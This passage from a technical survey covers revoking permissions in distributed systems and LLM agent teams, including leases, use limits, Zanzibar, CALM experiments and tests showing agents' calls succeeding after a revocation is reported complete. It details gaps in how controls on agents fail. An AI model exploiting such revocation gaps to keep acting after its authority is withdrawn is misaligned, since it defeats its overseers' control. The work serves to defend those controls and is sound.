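Giving revocations priority blocks backdated actions, but it also blocks some legitimate ones. Suppose the payment gateway loses contact at 09:30, B pays an invoice through it at 09:40, and the clerk revokes B's payment grant, g2, at 10:00. Neither record refers to the other, so the payment and the revocation are concurrent. When the gateway reconnects, every server puts the revocation first and classes the payment as unauthorised, although B still had permission at 09:40. The servers can't rely on the payment's timestamp to establish that it came first, because a dishonest participant could have invented it.

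### What reconciliation cannot undo

Reconciliation repairs records, but it can't undo actions already taken. If the doctor has treated the patient under a statement that later loses its authorisation, the copies can drop the statement, but the treatment has still happened. Reconciliation also wouldn't recover the money paid for invoice 118. Even in a chat group, someone may have read the messages before the servers cancel their admission.

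The company can still use the corrected record as evidence that the payment was unauthorised and ask the supplier to return the money, much as a bank can bill a customer for an overdraft. This works if the supplier is known and is willing and able to pay. It wouldn't help if an agent had sent confidential invoices to a stranger.

The gateway can't solve the problem by waiting until B's authorisation is final, because in this design a concurrent revocation might arrive at any time. To rule that out, the gateway would have to hear from everyone who could have issued one, which is the barrier the designers wanted to avoid.

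### Leases and the cost of renewal

A lease limits the damage in advance because it expires after a set time. In *Leases*, Gray and Cheriton (1989) proposed them for file servers whose clients keep copies of files. Until its lease expires, a client can read its copy without asking the server, and the server won't change the file without the client's approval. When somebody wants to change the file, the server asks every leaseholder for approval, and each one that approves discards its copy. If a leaseholder doesn't answer, the server waits for that lease to expire and then makes the change.

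The same method works for permissions, with the grant as the file and its revocation as the change. Suppose the payment gateway holds a five-minute lease on the record that g2 is active. When the clerk revokes g2, the authority asks the gateway to discard that record. The authority can report the revocation complete once the gateway replies or, if the gateway is cut off, after five minutes without a reply. It still waits at a barrier, but only for a limited time.

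In exchange, the gateway must keep renewing the lease, even if nobody ever revokes anything. Gray and Cheriton calculate what this costs. If a client reads a file R times a second and its lease lasts t seconds, each renewal covers on average 1 + Rt reads. The renewal traffic is therefore

1 / (1 + Rt)

of the traffic needed to check with the server at every read. In a trace of file use on the V operating system, R was 0.864, so a ten-second lease cuts the traffic to about a tenth. Longer leases save little more. With ten-second leases, the server's total traffic was only 4.5% higher than with leases that never expire.

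A client can renew all its leases in a single request. For widely shared files that rarely change, Gray and Cheriton suggest that the server instead broadcast renewals to all clients at regular intervals. To change such a file, the server leaves it out of the next broadcast and waits for the old leases to end, so it doesn't need a list of leaseholders. An authority that renewed permissions by broadcast could also work without such a list. If the company had added a second payment gateway without telling the authority, that gateway would stop honouring g2 when its lease ended, just like the registered one.

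Leases depend on clocks. If the authority's clock runs fast or the gateway's runs slow, the authority may report that a lease has ended while the gateway still honours it. The opposite errors only cause some unnecessary renewals. Gray and Cheriton require at least a known limit on how far clocks can drift. In their design, a server that crashes and loses its list of leases must, after restarting, wait for the length of the longest lease it had granted before it can change any file. An authority that lost its list would have to delay confirming revocations in the same way.

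In the Andrew file system, clients' copies of files had no expiry date. The server notified clients when a file changed, but it went ahead with the change even if it couldn't reach one of them. The unreachable client could keep using its old copy until it next contacted the server, and it checked in only every ten minutes.

### Who decides what is recent enough

Certificates also raise the question of who should choose the time limit. Issuers commonly published a list of revoked certificates regularly, perhaps once a week, and anyone relying on a certificate had to download the latest list. In 1998 the cryptographer Rivest objected in *Can We Eliminate Certificate Revocation Lists?* that this let the issuer decide how recent the information would be, although the person who accepts a certificate bears the risk. A badge checker at the door of a sensitive room may want proof of employment that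 is at most a day old, and a weekly list can't provide it.

Rivest would have the holder supply the fresh evidence, most simply a newly issued certificate, which someone dismissed yesterday could not obtain. In the invoice deployment, B would have to fetch a new token whenever the old one was too old for the payment gateway to accept. The gateway could refuse the old token without contacting the authority, but B could not pay while the authority was unreachable.

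Rivest also proposed that each certificate carry two dates. The issuer guarantees the certificate until the earlier date, so nobody needs to check for a revocation before then. Between the two dates it is probably still good, and a careful recipient can ask for a newer one. After the later date it is invalid. The guarantee removes the non-monotone step because the issuer can't revoke the certificate while the guarantee lasts. Li and Feigenbaum replied that the difficulty returns between the two dates, when a certificate can still go from valid to invalid, so they preferred dated statements.

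They also defended revocation lists. A complete, dated list shows that every certificate not on it was still in force on that date, which suits a server that handles many certificates. Short proofs about individual certificates suit browsers better, because each browser checks only a few. If issuers keep revoked certificates on the list for long enough, recipients can also use each new list to find transactions they should not have accepted since the previous one. This check, like reconciliation in Matrix, finds mistakes but does not prevent them.

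It is hard to handle stolen keys without treating the lack of a report as evidence that a key is safe. Rivest wanted the owner of a stolen key to publish a "suicide note" signed with that key. A group of "suicide bureaus" would collect these notes, and a bureau would issue a certificate of health for a key if it had received no evidence against that key since its registration. The person who accepts a key then no longer has to look for revocations, but the bureau does, and it too relies on having received nothing. Rivest therefore assumes that the bureaus share a fast and reliable network.

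### Limiting the number of uses

A fast agent can do a great deal of harm within a short lease, so *The Bureaucracy of Speed* (Parakhin, 2026) compares time limits with a limit on the number of operations. The paper treats an agent's permission like data in a processor's cache, a local copy that may be out of date. Parakhin works at Okta, which sells identity management and so has a commercial interest in how agents obtain permissions.

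Let v be the number of operations an agent performs per tick, the unit of time in Parakhin's simulation. If the authority sends a revocation that takes Δ ticks to arrive, the agent can perform up to v × Δ operations before it arrives. If the agent has a lease of T ticks, it can perform up to v × T operations after a revocation, with the worst case occurring when the revocation comes just after a renewal.

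Suppose a permission allows n uses, after which the agent must ask the authority for more. If the authority revokes the permission after k uses, the agent can make only n − k more before it has to ask, and the authority then refuses. So at most n unauthorised operations can follow the revocation, however fast the agent works.

Parakhin also tests a strategy in which the agent checks with the authority every c ticks. The table gives the results for an agent that performs 100 operations per tick.

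| Strategy | Limit on unauthorised operations | Setting | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pushed revocation | v × Δ | Δ = 5 ticks | 500 |
| Lease | v × T | T = 60 ticks | 6,000 |
| Periodic check | v × (Δ + c) | c = 23 ticks | 2,400 |
| Limited uses | n | n = 50 | 50 |

The periodic check's result matches its formula only if the delay is one tick. With the scenario's stated delay of five ticks, the formula would give a limit of 2,800.

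Parakhin ran the four strategies in three scenarios, with ten random seeds for each combination (120 runs). The table comes from a scenario in which a single agent updates customer records at a constant speed and the authority revokes its permission at the start. Nothing in this scenario is random, so all ten runs of each strategy gave exactly the same number, which the simulation calculates by multiplying the numbers in the formula. Parakhin takes the identical results as confirmation that the formulas are exact. They show that the program works as intended, but provide no evidence about how real agents behave.

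The gap between 6,000 and 50 also follows from the settings. An agent that performs 100 operations per tick uses up an allowance of 50 twice per tick, so it contacts the authority 120 times in the 60 ticks that one lease covers. Renewing 120 times as often cuts the possible damage by a factor of 120, and a lease of half a tick would do the same. The advantage of limiting uses is that the possible damage stays capped at n operations if the agent speeds up, whereas under a lease it grows with the agent's speed.

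The advantage of use limits can disappear when agents are slower. In a banking scenario, the authority revoked permissions along a chain of delegations, and agents acted at random in about half the ticks. Pushed revocation allowed an average of 14.9 unauthorised operations, compared with 29.9 for leases and 32.3 for a limit of 60 uses. The agents worked too slowly to use up their allowances before a pushed message would have arrived. Timing also helped the leases, which lasted 120 ticks but had only 20 left when the revocation came.

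In the last scenario, a monitor automatically revokes an agent's permissions when it detects a sudden burst of activity. Limiting how many times the agent could use its permissions led to 16 unauthorised operations on average, compared with about 2,951 under a lease. But the lease lasted 3,000 ticks and the simulation ended after 300, so the lease could not expire. A longer simulation would have made the difference even larger.

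The limit of n applies to each permission separately. If B had four permissions with 50 uses each, it could perform 200 unauthorised operations. Agents further down a chain of delegations may also have their own allowances. The limit also doesn't depend on how much harm each operation does. Fifty payments of €5,000 come to €250,000, and Parakhin acknowledges that a compromised agent could choose the most damaging operations. An allotment in euros would limit the loss more directly.

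Somebody also has to count the uses, and if the agent counts its own, the limit depends on the agent's honesty. If two payment gateways accept the same permission, the n uses have to be divided between them, as with a shared spending limit.

Finally, with only a limit on uses, the authority can't know when a revocation is complete, because a disconnected agent with ten uses left could still use them a month later. If a permission expires after n uses or T ticks, whichever comes first, an agent that performs at most v operations per tick can carry out no more than the smaller of n and v × T unauthorised operations, and the authority can report the revocation complete once T ticks have passed.

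### Paying for order in Zanzibar

Google accepts the overhead of coordination in Zanzibar, which controls who can open what in Drive, Photos, YouTube and other services. Pang, Caceres and colleagues (2019) report in *Zanzibar* that the system stores more than two trillion permission records and answers more than 10 million queries a second.

Its designers wanted to prevent what they call the "new enemy" problem. Suppose Alice removes Bob from a document's list of readers and then asks Charlie to add new text. If a server checks Bob's access against a copy of the list from before the removal, Bob can read the new text. The problem can also arise between two changes to permissions. Alice might remove Bob from a folder and then have Charlie move documents into it, where they inherit the folder's list of readers. If a server ignores the order of these changes, Bob may see the documents.

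Matrix orders events by the references between them, but Alice might have asked Charlie by phone, which leaves no reference. Zanzibar instead stores permissions in Spanner, Google's worldwide database. Spanner uses closely synchronised clocks to timestamp each change, so if one change leads to another, the second always has the later timestamp.

When Charlie saves the new text, the document service checks with Zanzibar whether Charlie may edit the document. Zanzibar returns its answer and a token called a "zookie", which encodes the current time, and the service stores the zookie with the text. When Bob tries to open the document, the service sends the zookie to Zanzibar, which must check Bob's access using permissions at least as recent as that time. Alice removed Bob before Charlie added the text, so the check takes the removal into account.

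This protects new content, but Zanzibar can still use stale permissions. It may use any copy of the permissions at least as recent as the zookie, and it usually uses one already nearby. If Alice removes Bob and nobody edits the document afterwards, Bob may be able to read the existing text for a little longer.

Pang and colleagues accept this because checking the latest permissions every time would require worldwide synchronisation. Requests with zookies more than ten seconds old are about a hundred times as common as requests with newer ones, and servers can usually answer them from a local copy, typically within about 3 milliseconds. Requests with newer zookies often require a round trip to another region. Permission changes are slowest because they always need coordination, but they are also rare. At peak, Zanzibar handled about 25,000 changes and 4.2 million checks a second.

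In the invoice deployment, zookies would protect only invoices filed after a revocation. If the clerk revoked g2 and then filed invoice 123, a check with that invoice's zookie would have to account for the revocation. Invoice 118 was on file before the revocation, so a check with its older zookie might not. The gateway could instead always check the latest permissions, as Zanzibar does before an edit. But Zanzibar doesn't require the check and the edit to happen in one step, so a revocation could still come between the check and the payment.

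### When the authority is out of reach

Suppose B pays an invoice of €1,000 every ten seconds, and the payment gateway loses contact with the authority just after renewing B's permission. The outage lasts an hour, long enough for 360 payments. The table compares what happens if the clerk revokes g2 at the start of the hour with what happens if nobody does.

| Design | What the gateway does | Unauthorised payments if the clerk revokes g2 | Legitimate payments refused if nobody does |
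|---|---|---|---|
| Pushed revocation without expiry | Keeps paying | 360 | 0 |
| Later reconciliation | Keeps paying, then corrects its records | 360 | 0 |
| Five-minute lease | Pays until the lease ends | 30 | 330 |
| Limit of five uses | Pays five invoices | 5 | 355 |
| Fresh check before each payment | Refuses every payment | 0 | 360 |

The last two columns always add up to 360 because the gateway can't detect whether the clerk has revoked g2, so it makes the same payments in both cases. The Complete CAP theorem shows that this tradeoff is unavoidable, so no protocol can improve both columns. But a company can choose a different row for each tool. For example, it might let agents read invoices throughout the hour but refuse their payments after five minutes.

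The designs also differ in what the authority can tell the clerk during the hour. With a lease, it can report after five minutes, plus an allowance for clock errors, that B can make no more payments. With a limit on uses, it can report from the start that B will make at most five payments, but not when the last one will happen. If every payment requires a fresh check, the revocation takes effect at once, except for any payment the authority has already approved. With pushed revocation or later reconciliation, the authority can't guarantee anything until the gateway reconnects.

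Reconciliation has an advantage if someone on the gateway's side of the partition can also revoke. That person can withdraw B's permission at the gateway immediately, without contacting the authority, and the other participants will accept the revocation when they receive it. If only a central authority can revoke, nobody on that side can stop B before its lease or allowance runs out.

Fresh checks are practical only if the authority is almost always available. Pang and colleagues note that services would have to deny their users access if Zanzibar didn't respond. They report that it was available more than 99.999% of the time over three years, with less than two minutes of worldwide downtime in each quarter. To achieve this, Google keeps copies of the permissions in more than 30 locations and runs more than 10,000 servers. A company with a single authorisation server can expect longer outages,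 during which its agents couldn't do any work that requires a fresh check.

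## Experiments with teams of language models

The classifications of permissions and stops assume that agents give only outputs that their specification permits. Language models may give other outputs, so only experiments can show whether monotonicity predicts when teams of them fail without coordination. There is little experimental evidence. A management researcher has published an application of CALM to LLM agents, which consists of a theorem, a classification of office work and a simulation with three language models. It appeared before 28 April, when Meiklejohn (2026) wrote in *Getting Up to Speed on Multi-Agent Systems, Part 5* that CALM was "Not yet applied to LLM agents in print".

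### From types of teamwork to monotonicity

The theorem starts from a scheme published in 1967 by the organisation theorist James Thompson, who sorted work by how the people doing it depend on one another. The researcher formally defined each type and proved whether tasks of that type are monotone.

| Interdependence | Definition | Monotone? | Workflows out of 65 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled | Agents work separately, each part is monotone, and the parts always merge | Yes | 39 |
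| Sequential | Work passes in one direction, and a fuller input never makes an agent retract its output | Yes, if each agent receives the earlier work first | 9 |
| Reciprocal | Agents depend on each other, and one agent's action narrows what another may do | No | 17 |

The proof for reciprocal tasks uses a shared budget of 100. If one agent proposes to spend 70, the split (70, 30) is still permitted, but if the other agent then proposes 50, no permitted split includes both proposals. The theorem assumes that agents evaluate their inputs deterministically, that messages arrive reliably, and that the agents' information eventually becomes consistent.

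Much of the result follows from the definitions. By definition, a pooled task has monotone parts that always merge, and a reciprocal task has permitted outcomes that shrink, so the hard step is deciding which definition a real task meets. The researcher also defines "monotone" by Relational Monotonicity, the weaker condition that misses conflicts between equally acceptable answers.

The researcher offers five questions for everyday use. A task counts as non-monotone if its parts draw on a shared pool, if a constraint requires something to be absent, if one agent's output can make another's wrong, or if correctness depends on the specific content of another agent's output. Otherwise, the task is monotone if its outputs always combine into a valid whole. Classifying tasks by the question about content conflicts with the theorem. For example, a report whose third section builds on its second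 is sequential, and therefore monotone if the sections arrive in order, but it counts as non-monotone under this question. The researcher accepts such errors because they only waste effort on needless coordination, whereas omitting necessary coordination produces wrong results.

### How much office work is monotone

The 65 workflows come from a standard list of business processes kept by the American Productivity & Quality Center. Each uses two to five agents. The researcher classified 48 of them (74%) as monotone, including the nine whose steps must run in order.

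Two language models then labelled the same 65 workflows and agreed with the researcher on at least 95% of them. In every error, they labelled a monotone workflow non-monotone. One of the models, GPT-4.1 mini, also classified 13,417 tasks from O*NET, the US government's database of occupations. It labelled 42% of them monotone, ranging from 32% for managers to 52% for scientists. The agreement with the researcher shows only that the models can reproduce one person's judgement about team workflows. Most O*NET entries describe one person's work, not how several agents would divide it, so the models' accuracy on them is unknown.

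All 17 non-monotone workflows involve a limited resource that several parties share, such as a budget, a production line, a vehicle fleet or a pool of job applicants. They therefore cover only one source of non-monotonicity, which also makes a shared spending limit hard to enforce. None of the 65 workflows is a revocation or a stop. Judged by the researcher's questions, paying under a grant would be non-monotone because it requires that the grant has not been revoked, but nothing in the data tests this.

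The labels also depend on how one describes the task. The researcher described ten of the workflows in a different but reasonable way and classified them again, and three changed groups:

- A product review with several stages became non-monotone once later reviewers could reject earlier specifications.
- Dividing an investment budget became monotone once each division had its own allotment in advance.
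- Assigning technicians to jobs became monotone once each region had its own technicians.

The workflow closest to the invoice deployment processes bills through a chain of approvals and is one of the nine sequential workflows. If a later approver can reject a bill that an earlier one accepted, the workflow should become non-monotone for the same reason as the product review.

The researcher estimates that 60% to 74% of workflows are monotone. The lower figure treats every borderline case as non-monotone. But two of the three changes were toward monotone, so 74% is not an upper limit. A company that divided more of its resources in advance would have a larger share of monotone work.

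### Ten tasks with and without an orchestrator

For the simulation, the researcher chose four pooled tasks, two sequential tasks and four reciprocal tasks, and divided each among three to five agents. In the uncoordinated condition, each agent received only a description of its own part and, in sequential tasks, the previous agent's work. A program then joined the outputs. In the coordinated condition, an orchestrator planned the assignments, passed on intermediate results, reviewed everything and settled conflicting requests.

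GPT-4.1 mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 served as the agents. Ten repetitions of each combination gave 600 runs. GPT-4.1 mini also judged whether each result was valid.

Without coordination, the four non-monotone tasks never produced a valid result, while the monotone tasks produced valid results close to 100% of the time. A separate program added up the amounts in all 120 uncoordinated runs of the non-monotone tasks and confirmed that every run exceeded its limit. Coordinated runs used 2.3 to 4.4 times as many tokens, the units of text that providers bill for. The pooled tasks used about 2.5 to 4 times as many with coordination, although they had almost no errors to correct.

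The judge was less reliable on the coordinated runs. For Claude Haiku 4.5, the judge agreed with the program on only 22 of the 37 non-monotone results that the program could read. Where the two disagreed, the judge had assessed the agents' original requests instead of the orchestrator's final allocation.

The pattern fits CALM, but the theorem does not predict a score of zero. If a specification is non-monotone, uncoordinated agents can conflict, but they won't always. In one task, five divisions requested money from a budget of $50 million. If each had asked for $9 million, the total would have been within the budget without coordination, so the failures also depend on how much the agents asked for. The repeated runs add little evidence because the researcher set the models' temperature, which controls how randomly they choose words, to zero. Ten runs of the same task with the same model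 were probably much alike, so there are about twelve distinct cases (four tasks with three models) instead of 120.

The near-perfect scores on monotone tasks were also due to easy criteria. A strategy document was valid if it covered four named topics and gave each an objective and at least one initiative. The marketing task was more demanding because the texts for four channels could not contradict one another on the product's name or main selling point. The texts will fit together if the agents' instructions supply both. But if each agent has to invent a selling point, the team must choose one, which requires a commitment even though the task is classified as pooled. The researcher calls hidden constraints of this kind the most dangerous source of error.

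It is also unclear whether the uncoordinated agents failed for lack of coordination or for lack of information. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov (2026), in *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, cite a proof by Ao and colleagues that a comparison cannot separate the two if one team has more information than the other. In this experiment, the orchestrator had every agent's request, while the uncoordinated agents had only their own instructions. The experiment could have included a third condition in which each of the five divisions was told in advance to request at most $10 million. If those teams had succeeded, the experiment would have shown that agents can respect a shared limit without communicating while they work.

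Other experiments control for information or computing power but don't test monotonicity. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov gave five team structures the same model, tools and prompt template, and had them forecast 100 questions from a prediction market. Three of their five predictions about the structures' errors held, but no difference between two structures remained statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. *Capable language models can outgrow the benefits of collaboration* (2026) compares 260 configurations on six benchmarks with the same prompts, tools and computing budgets, and predicts performance from measurements of coordination and of the models' abilities. Such results help show whether a team does better work than a single agent, while CALM concerns whether the team members' outputs can contradict one another.

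### Agents that each keep within the budget

Sterling (2026), in *Provably Auditable and Safe LLM Agents from Human-Authored Ontologies*, describes the shared-budget failure with a smaller example. Two agents have a joint budget of $100,000. One can spend $45,000 and the other $60,000, and each can read only its own records. Either payment is within the budget, but together they come to $105,000. Database researchers call this write skew, where each transaction is valid given the data it read but the combination breaks a rule. Neither agent makes a mistake in this thought experiment, so a more capable model would not prevent the failure.

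Sterling's remedy is to let agents propose changes but not make them. A "meta-agent" with access to the full state checks each proposal against the rules, accepts or rejects it, and records the decision in a log that nobody can edit. The part that decides is ordinary code that works through a checklist. Sterling proves that the rules hold whatever the agents propose, even if a model invents facts or an attacker has manipulated it. In CALM's terms, the meta-agent is the single owner of every decision about the shared budget. An agent that cannot reach the meta-agent has to wait, and the meta-agent enforces even a badly written rule exactly as written. Sterling contrasts this with the common practice of asking another language model whether a change is acceptable, which provides no guarantee if that model is wrong.

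The orchestrator in the simulation could wait until the agents had finished, because their requests were only text. But payments require a decision before they are made, and Sterling's meta-agent provides that decision.

Agents can also overwrite each other's work. *Multi-Agent Systems Have a Distributed Systems Problem* (Meiklejohn, 2026) describes two coding agents that worked on separate copies of a project and each created a database change numbered 267. The files had the same name but different contents, and the later one silently replaced the earlier one. This is the same problem as the two employees numbered 7, except that one record was also lost. It is a single anecdote, but it happened in real work, not in a conflict designed by a researcher.

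### Does permitting several answers allow for randomness?

Nechepurenko and Shuvalov list three properties of language-model agents that break the usual assumptions of distributed computing, though they don't measure any of the three. An agent's output is a random sample, so the same input can produce different outputs. Messages are ordinary prose with no guaranteed format. The meaning of a message can drift as agents pass it on, even if no single step contains an obvious error.

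CALM can accommodate some randomness, because a specification may permit several outputs for one input. Suppose two copies of agent A check the same invoice and may report any errors they find. If one reports a wrong date and the other a wrong total, the clerk can combine the reports, so it does not matter which errors each copy mentioned. Now suppose B has paid a supplier twice, and two copies of an agent may each cancel either payment. If they cancel different payments, the supplier receives nothing, even though either cancellation alone was acceptable. Only the error-checking task satisfies Lifted Monotonicity, because any two of its reports have a common extension.

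Hellerstein notes that even when the condition holds, participants with the same input may be in different states, although they can still reach a common one. This makes a shared log less effective as a remedy. A shared log keeps copies of a database consistent because each command has one result, but two language models that read the same log may still decide differently. The log therefore has to record their decisions as well as their instructions.

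Permitting several answers doesn't help when an agent gives an output that the specification forbids, such as a report of an error that isn't in the invoice. A designer could change the specification to permit every output the model could give, but these would include both "pay" and "do not pay" for the same invoice, and the specification would no longer be monotone. The theorem also doesn't distinguish an agent that gives a forbidden output once in a million calls from one that does so every day. A component outside the model has to reject such outputs, or somebody has to measure how often they occur.

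### When does one message extend another?

Prose creates a more basic difficulty, because CALM requires an order on outputs that determines whether one output adds to another. Suppose agent A first writes "Invoice 120 looks fine" and later writes "Invoice 120 looks fine, but check the bank details". The second message might add to the first or withdraw it. Unless the designer has a rule for deciding which, A's reports can't be classified as monotone or non-monotone.

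A useful order on messages lies between two simple extremes. If a message extends only an identical message, every rewording counts as a contradiction, and this order requires the most commitments. Nothing counts as a contradiction if every message extends every other, so all reports are monotone and the guarantee is trivial. Hellerstein's definition permits an order between these extremes because it allows two paraphrases to count as equivalent.

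The order must also be transitive, meaning that if message 2 extends message 1 and message 3 extends message 2, then message 3 must extend message 1. Small changes in meaning as a message is passed along can break this requirement. Suppose a clerk writes "Pay the invoices once I have approved them". The orchestrator shortens this to "Pay the approved invoices", and a sub-agent passes it on as "The invoices are approved, so pay them". A language model that compares each message with the one before might accept both rewordings as restatements, although the last message contradicts the first. Its judgements would then not form an order, and the theorem would not apply to them.

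*SayWhen* (2026) shows how to build an order for a narrow kind of language, used in dialogue systems that start speaking before they have settled on a full response. It compares typed acts, which are structured records such as "look up this" or "report this fact", rather than sentences. For example, a date with a year extends the same day and month without one. If several plans for the response are still possible, the system may say what they have in common. This commits it to nothing beyond the correct plan, as long as the correct plan is among the candidates, the conversion into standard records is sound, and the final wording adds no further claim. The order is exact, but a system that gets its records from free text still depends on an accurate translation.

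Meiklejohn applies CALM to prose more directly, using a trip-planning experiment by Ou, Vaduguru and Fried. Teams with a shared notebook and an orchestrator produced a valid plan in 25% of cases, compared with 7.5% for a single agent. Meiklejohn argues that the notebook needed no heavy coordination because agents only added entries. But this argument covers only storing entries. An agent that books a hotel because the notebook contains no booking relies on the absence of an entry, like a gateway that pays because it has received no revocation. A later entry can also contradict an earlier one without deleting it. Meiklejohn is unsure how well techniques from distributed systems will carry over to language models.

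Designers can avoid the ambiguity of prose by writing permission and stop controls as typed records with identifiers and epochs, but the ambiguity returns if agents pass the controls on in their own words. Suppose the orchestrator tells agent B to "hold off on that supplier for now", and agent A later writes that "the supplier issue is sorted". B's language model has to infer whether A's message lifts the hold. If the authority instead revokes B's grant to pay that supplier, the payment gateway can refuse the payment once it has received the revocation, however B interprets the conversation.

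## Tests of when a revocation is complete

A gateway can refuse B's payments only after it has received the revocation, and the clerk can't observe that directly. The clerk sees only a status, such as "revoked" or "delivered", sent by the authority or a program between the authority and the gateway. *Revocation Is Not Complete at Receipt* (Liu, Yu and Zhang, 2026) defines what evidence would justify the status "complete" and measures what can happen when a system reports it too early. Liu and Yu also worked on *VERA*, the method for revoking a delegation without cutting off agents that have another source of authority.

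### Six stages

In the systems studied, the authority sends each revocation to a receiver, a program that stores it and passes it to a group of gateways. A revocation then goes through six stages.

| Stage | What has happened | What may still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| C0 | The authority has recorded the revocation | The message may not exist yet |
| C1 | The authority has put a signed message in its queue | The message may not have arrived |
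| C2 | The receiver has acknowledged the message | The receiver may not have stored it |
| C3 | The receiver has checked and stored the message | The gateways may not have it |
| C4 | Every gateway has stored the refusal and sent a receipt | A payment that a gateway approved earlier may still go out |
| C5 | No forbidden effect has occurred during a set period | An effect may occur later, or through an unlisted gateway |

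For a revoked delegation e, a set of gateways G and an observation period W, the revocation is complete when

C0(e) holds and, for every gateway g in G, both C4(g, e) and C5(g, e, W) hold.

C1 to C3 don't appear in this definition because they only record progress. C5 requires evidence from the place where the effect would appear, such as the bank's list of payments, because a gateway might report a refusal and pay anyway. Existing standards require less than this. For example, the draft standard Global Token Revocation lets an authority send a completion notice, but the notice covers only what the authority has done with its own tokens and sign-ins.

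Liu and colleagues prove that nobody can judge whether a revocation is complete from C0 to C3 alone. Suppose that in two runs the authority records and sends the same revocation, and the receiver acknowledges and stores it. In one run, every gateway then receives it and refuses all further calls. In the other, the link from the receiver to the payment gateway fails, and B makes another payment. An observer whose information ends at C3 has the same evidence in both runs, so it must give the same verdict, which will be wrong in one of them. The observer could reach a reliable verdict only with a further assumption, such as a known limit on message delay or a guarantee that gateways refuse calls when they lose contact.

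### One receiver cut off from its gateways

Liu and colleagues tested this on 16 rented cloud servers. Eight ran gateways. The other eight ran two receivers, a file service, a database service, a program that made tool calls, a program that caused the fault, and Keycloak (an open-source server for managing sign-ins and permissions) with its own database. Receiver 1 passed revocations to gateways 1 to 4, and receiver 2 to gateways 5 to 8. After each revocation, the calling program made 225 tool calls, each of which would create a file or a database row if a gateway allowed it.

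In the fault condition, a firewall rule blocked only the messages from receiver 2 to its four gateways. Keycloak could still reach receiver 2, and the calls could still reach every gateway, so a general outage can't explain the results. Receiver 2 returned a success code and stored the revocation, as it did without the fault. Its gateways then allowed all 112 calls they received, and all 112 took effect. Receiver 1's gateways refused the other 113. Once the researchers removed the firewall rule, receiver 2 delivered the revocation, and the gateways refused all 225 calls in a new set.

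The researchers ran this sequence in 30 blocks, then repeated all 30 on a second set of 16 servers. Every block gave the same numbers. Over 30 blocks, none of the 6,750 calls took effect under normal delivery, 3,360 did under the fault, and none did after recovery.

The assignment of calls to gateways fixed the share of calls that took effect at 112 in 225, or 49.78%, before the experiment began. Call i always went to gateway (i mod 8) + 1, so receiver 2's gateways received 112 of the calls. If receiver 2 had served only one gateway, about an eighth of the calls would have taken effect. The share therefore does not measure how often revocations fail in practice, and the sixtieth identical block adds little to the first few. The experiment shows that the authority can have proof of delivery and storage while half the gateways still honour the old permission.

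Changing the delivery method would not necessarily have repaired the fault. Keycloak can push revocations to a receiver or let the receiver poll for them, and in a separate test both methods made the gateways refuse calls. But once a receiver acknowledges a pushed message, Keycloak treats it as delivered and no longer returns it when the receiver polls. A repair mechanism would therefore have to detect the fault from the missing gateway receipts, because no acknowledgement is missing.

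The same gap appeared when the researchers replaced their own decision code with Open Policy Agent and used different software to cause the fault. This time they cut off the policy engine that handled files, and all 112 file calls took effect. That test ran on a single machine.

### An agent that keeps working

The 225 calls came from a fixed list, so they couldn't show how an agent reacts when a gateway starts refusing its calls. To test this, Liu and colleagues used the unmodified agent from MCPMark, a benchmark of tasks that agents carry out through MCP tools, with GPT-4.1 mini as its language model. The agent attempted ten file and database tasks, twice in each condition. The researchers revoked the agent's permission after its first tool call finished but before it received the result.

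Under normal delivery, the agent made 31 further calls across 17 of its 20 runs, and the gateways denied all of them. Under the fault, it made 344 further calls across 18 of 20 runs. The gateways allowed all of these, and the calls produced 145 effects, 66 on files and 79 in databases.

The agent made eleven times as many calls under the fault (344 versus 31), partly because an agent may give up after a few refusals but carries on when its calls succeed. The ratio therefore doesn't measure how much riskier the fault is. The effects are better evidence, since 16 of the 20 runs under the fault changed something and none of the runs under normal delivery did. The agent also performed poorly overall, as only 4 of the experiment's 60 runs, which included a condition without revocation, passed the benchmark's check.

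### Hypotheses that failed

Liu and colleagues also report two unfavorable results. In a simulation with 1,000 gateways, they compared ten ways of distributing revocations, using cost and performance limits they had set in advance. One method pushed each revocation to the gateways and added an independent repair path for gateways that missed it. Another had gateways regularly read a shared log.

| Gateways that the push could not reach | Method | Stale calls per gateway | Messages per gateway (limit 8.1) |
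|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | Push and repair | 0.9 | 8.0 |
| 20% | Reading a log | 50.5 | 6.0 |
| 50% | Push and repair | 1.7 | 9.5 |
| 50% | Reading a log | 50.5 | 6.0 |

With half the gateways out of reach, push and repair still allowed far fewer stale calls, but it exceeded the message limit. That limit was barely above what the method needed with 20% of gateways out of reach, and the method would have passed with a limit of ten messages. A company that feared stale payments more than network traffic might therefore accept the extra messages.

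The other hypothesis was that allocating protection by risk, instead of uniformly, would reduce harm and unauthorised effects by at least 30%. An earlier simulation had suggested this method. On 204 runs of benchmark tasks, both outcomes were slightly worse. The 95% interval for the difference in harm ran from −0.28 to 0.53, so the data are compatible with either a decrease or an increase in harm.

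### When every receipt has arrived

Receipts from all the gateways are not enough to show that a revocation is complete. Liu and colleagues wrote a monitor that specifies the gateways, the expected calls and the observation period in advance, then collects receipts and records of effects. They compared it with two simpler rules on eight test cases, only one of which was a completed revocation. The first rule declared completion at C3 and was wrong in the other seven cases. The second waited for every receipt and was wrong in five, because the observation period was still open, evidence about effects was missing, or a forbidden call or effect had already occurred. The monitor made no mistakes. The researchers made this comparison afterwards, on cases they had written to test the monitor, so it shows the kinds of error these rules can make but doesn't estimate how often they occur.

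Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *When Does Authorization End?*, found a real instance in Kafka, a system that stores streams of messages on servers called brokers. Santos-Grueiro's first model treated a revocation as complete once every broker on a fixed list had applied it. To test the model, Santos-Grueiro paused a write request just after it had passed its permission check, then revoked the permission. The list was complete, every broker had applied the revocation, and the system had reported completion, yet the request still wrote its message when it resumed. The brokers had the weakness of any split gateway, which checks a permission in one step and acts on it in another.

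Santos-Grueiro then added a gate that immediately refuses new uses of the permission and delays the completion report until earlier requests have finished. In a test deployment, the gate closed the gap for ordinary writes without delaying unrelated requests. It also widens the barrier, because the authority must now wait for requests in progress as well as for the brokers.

Santos-Grueiro treats authorisation as ended when nobody can use the grant for new requests and no request approved earlier can still cause a forbidden effect. Work that can cause only permitted effects may continue, so a revocation does not need to wait for all work to stop.

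### A worker with two sources of authority

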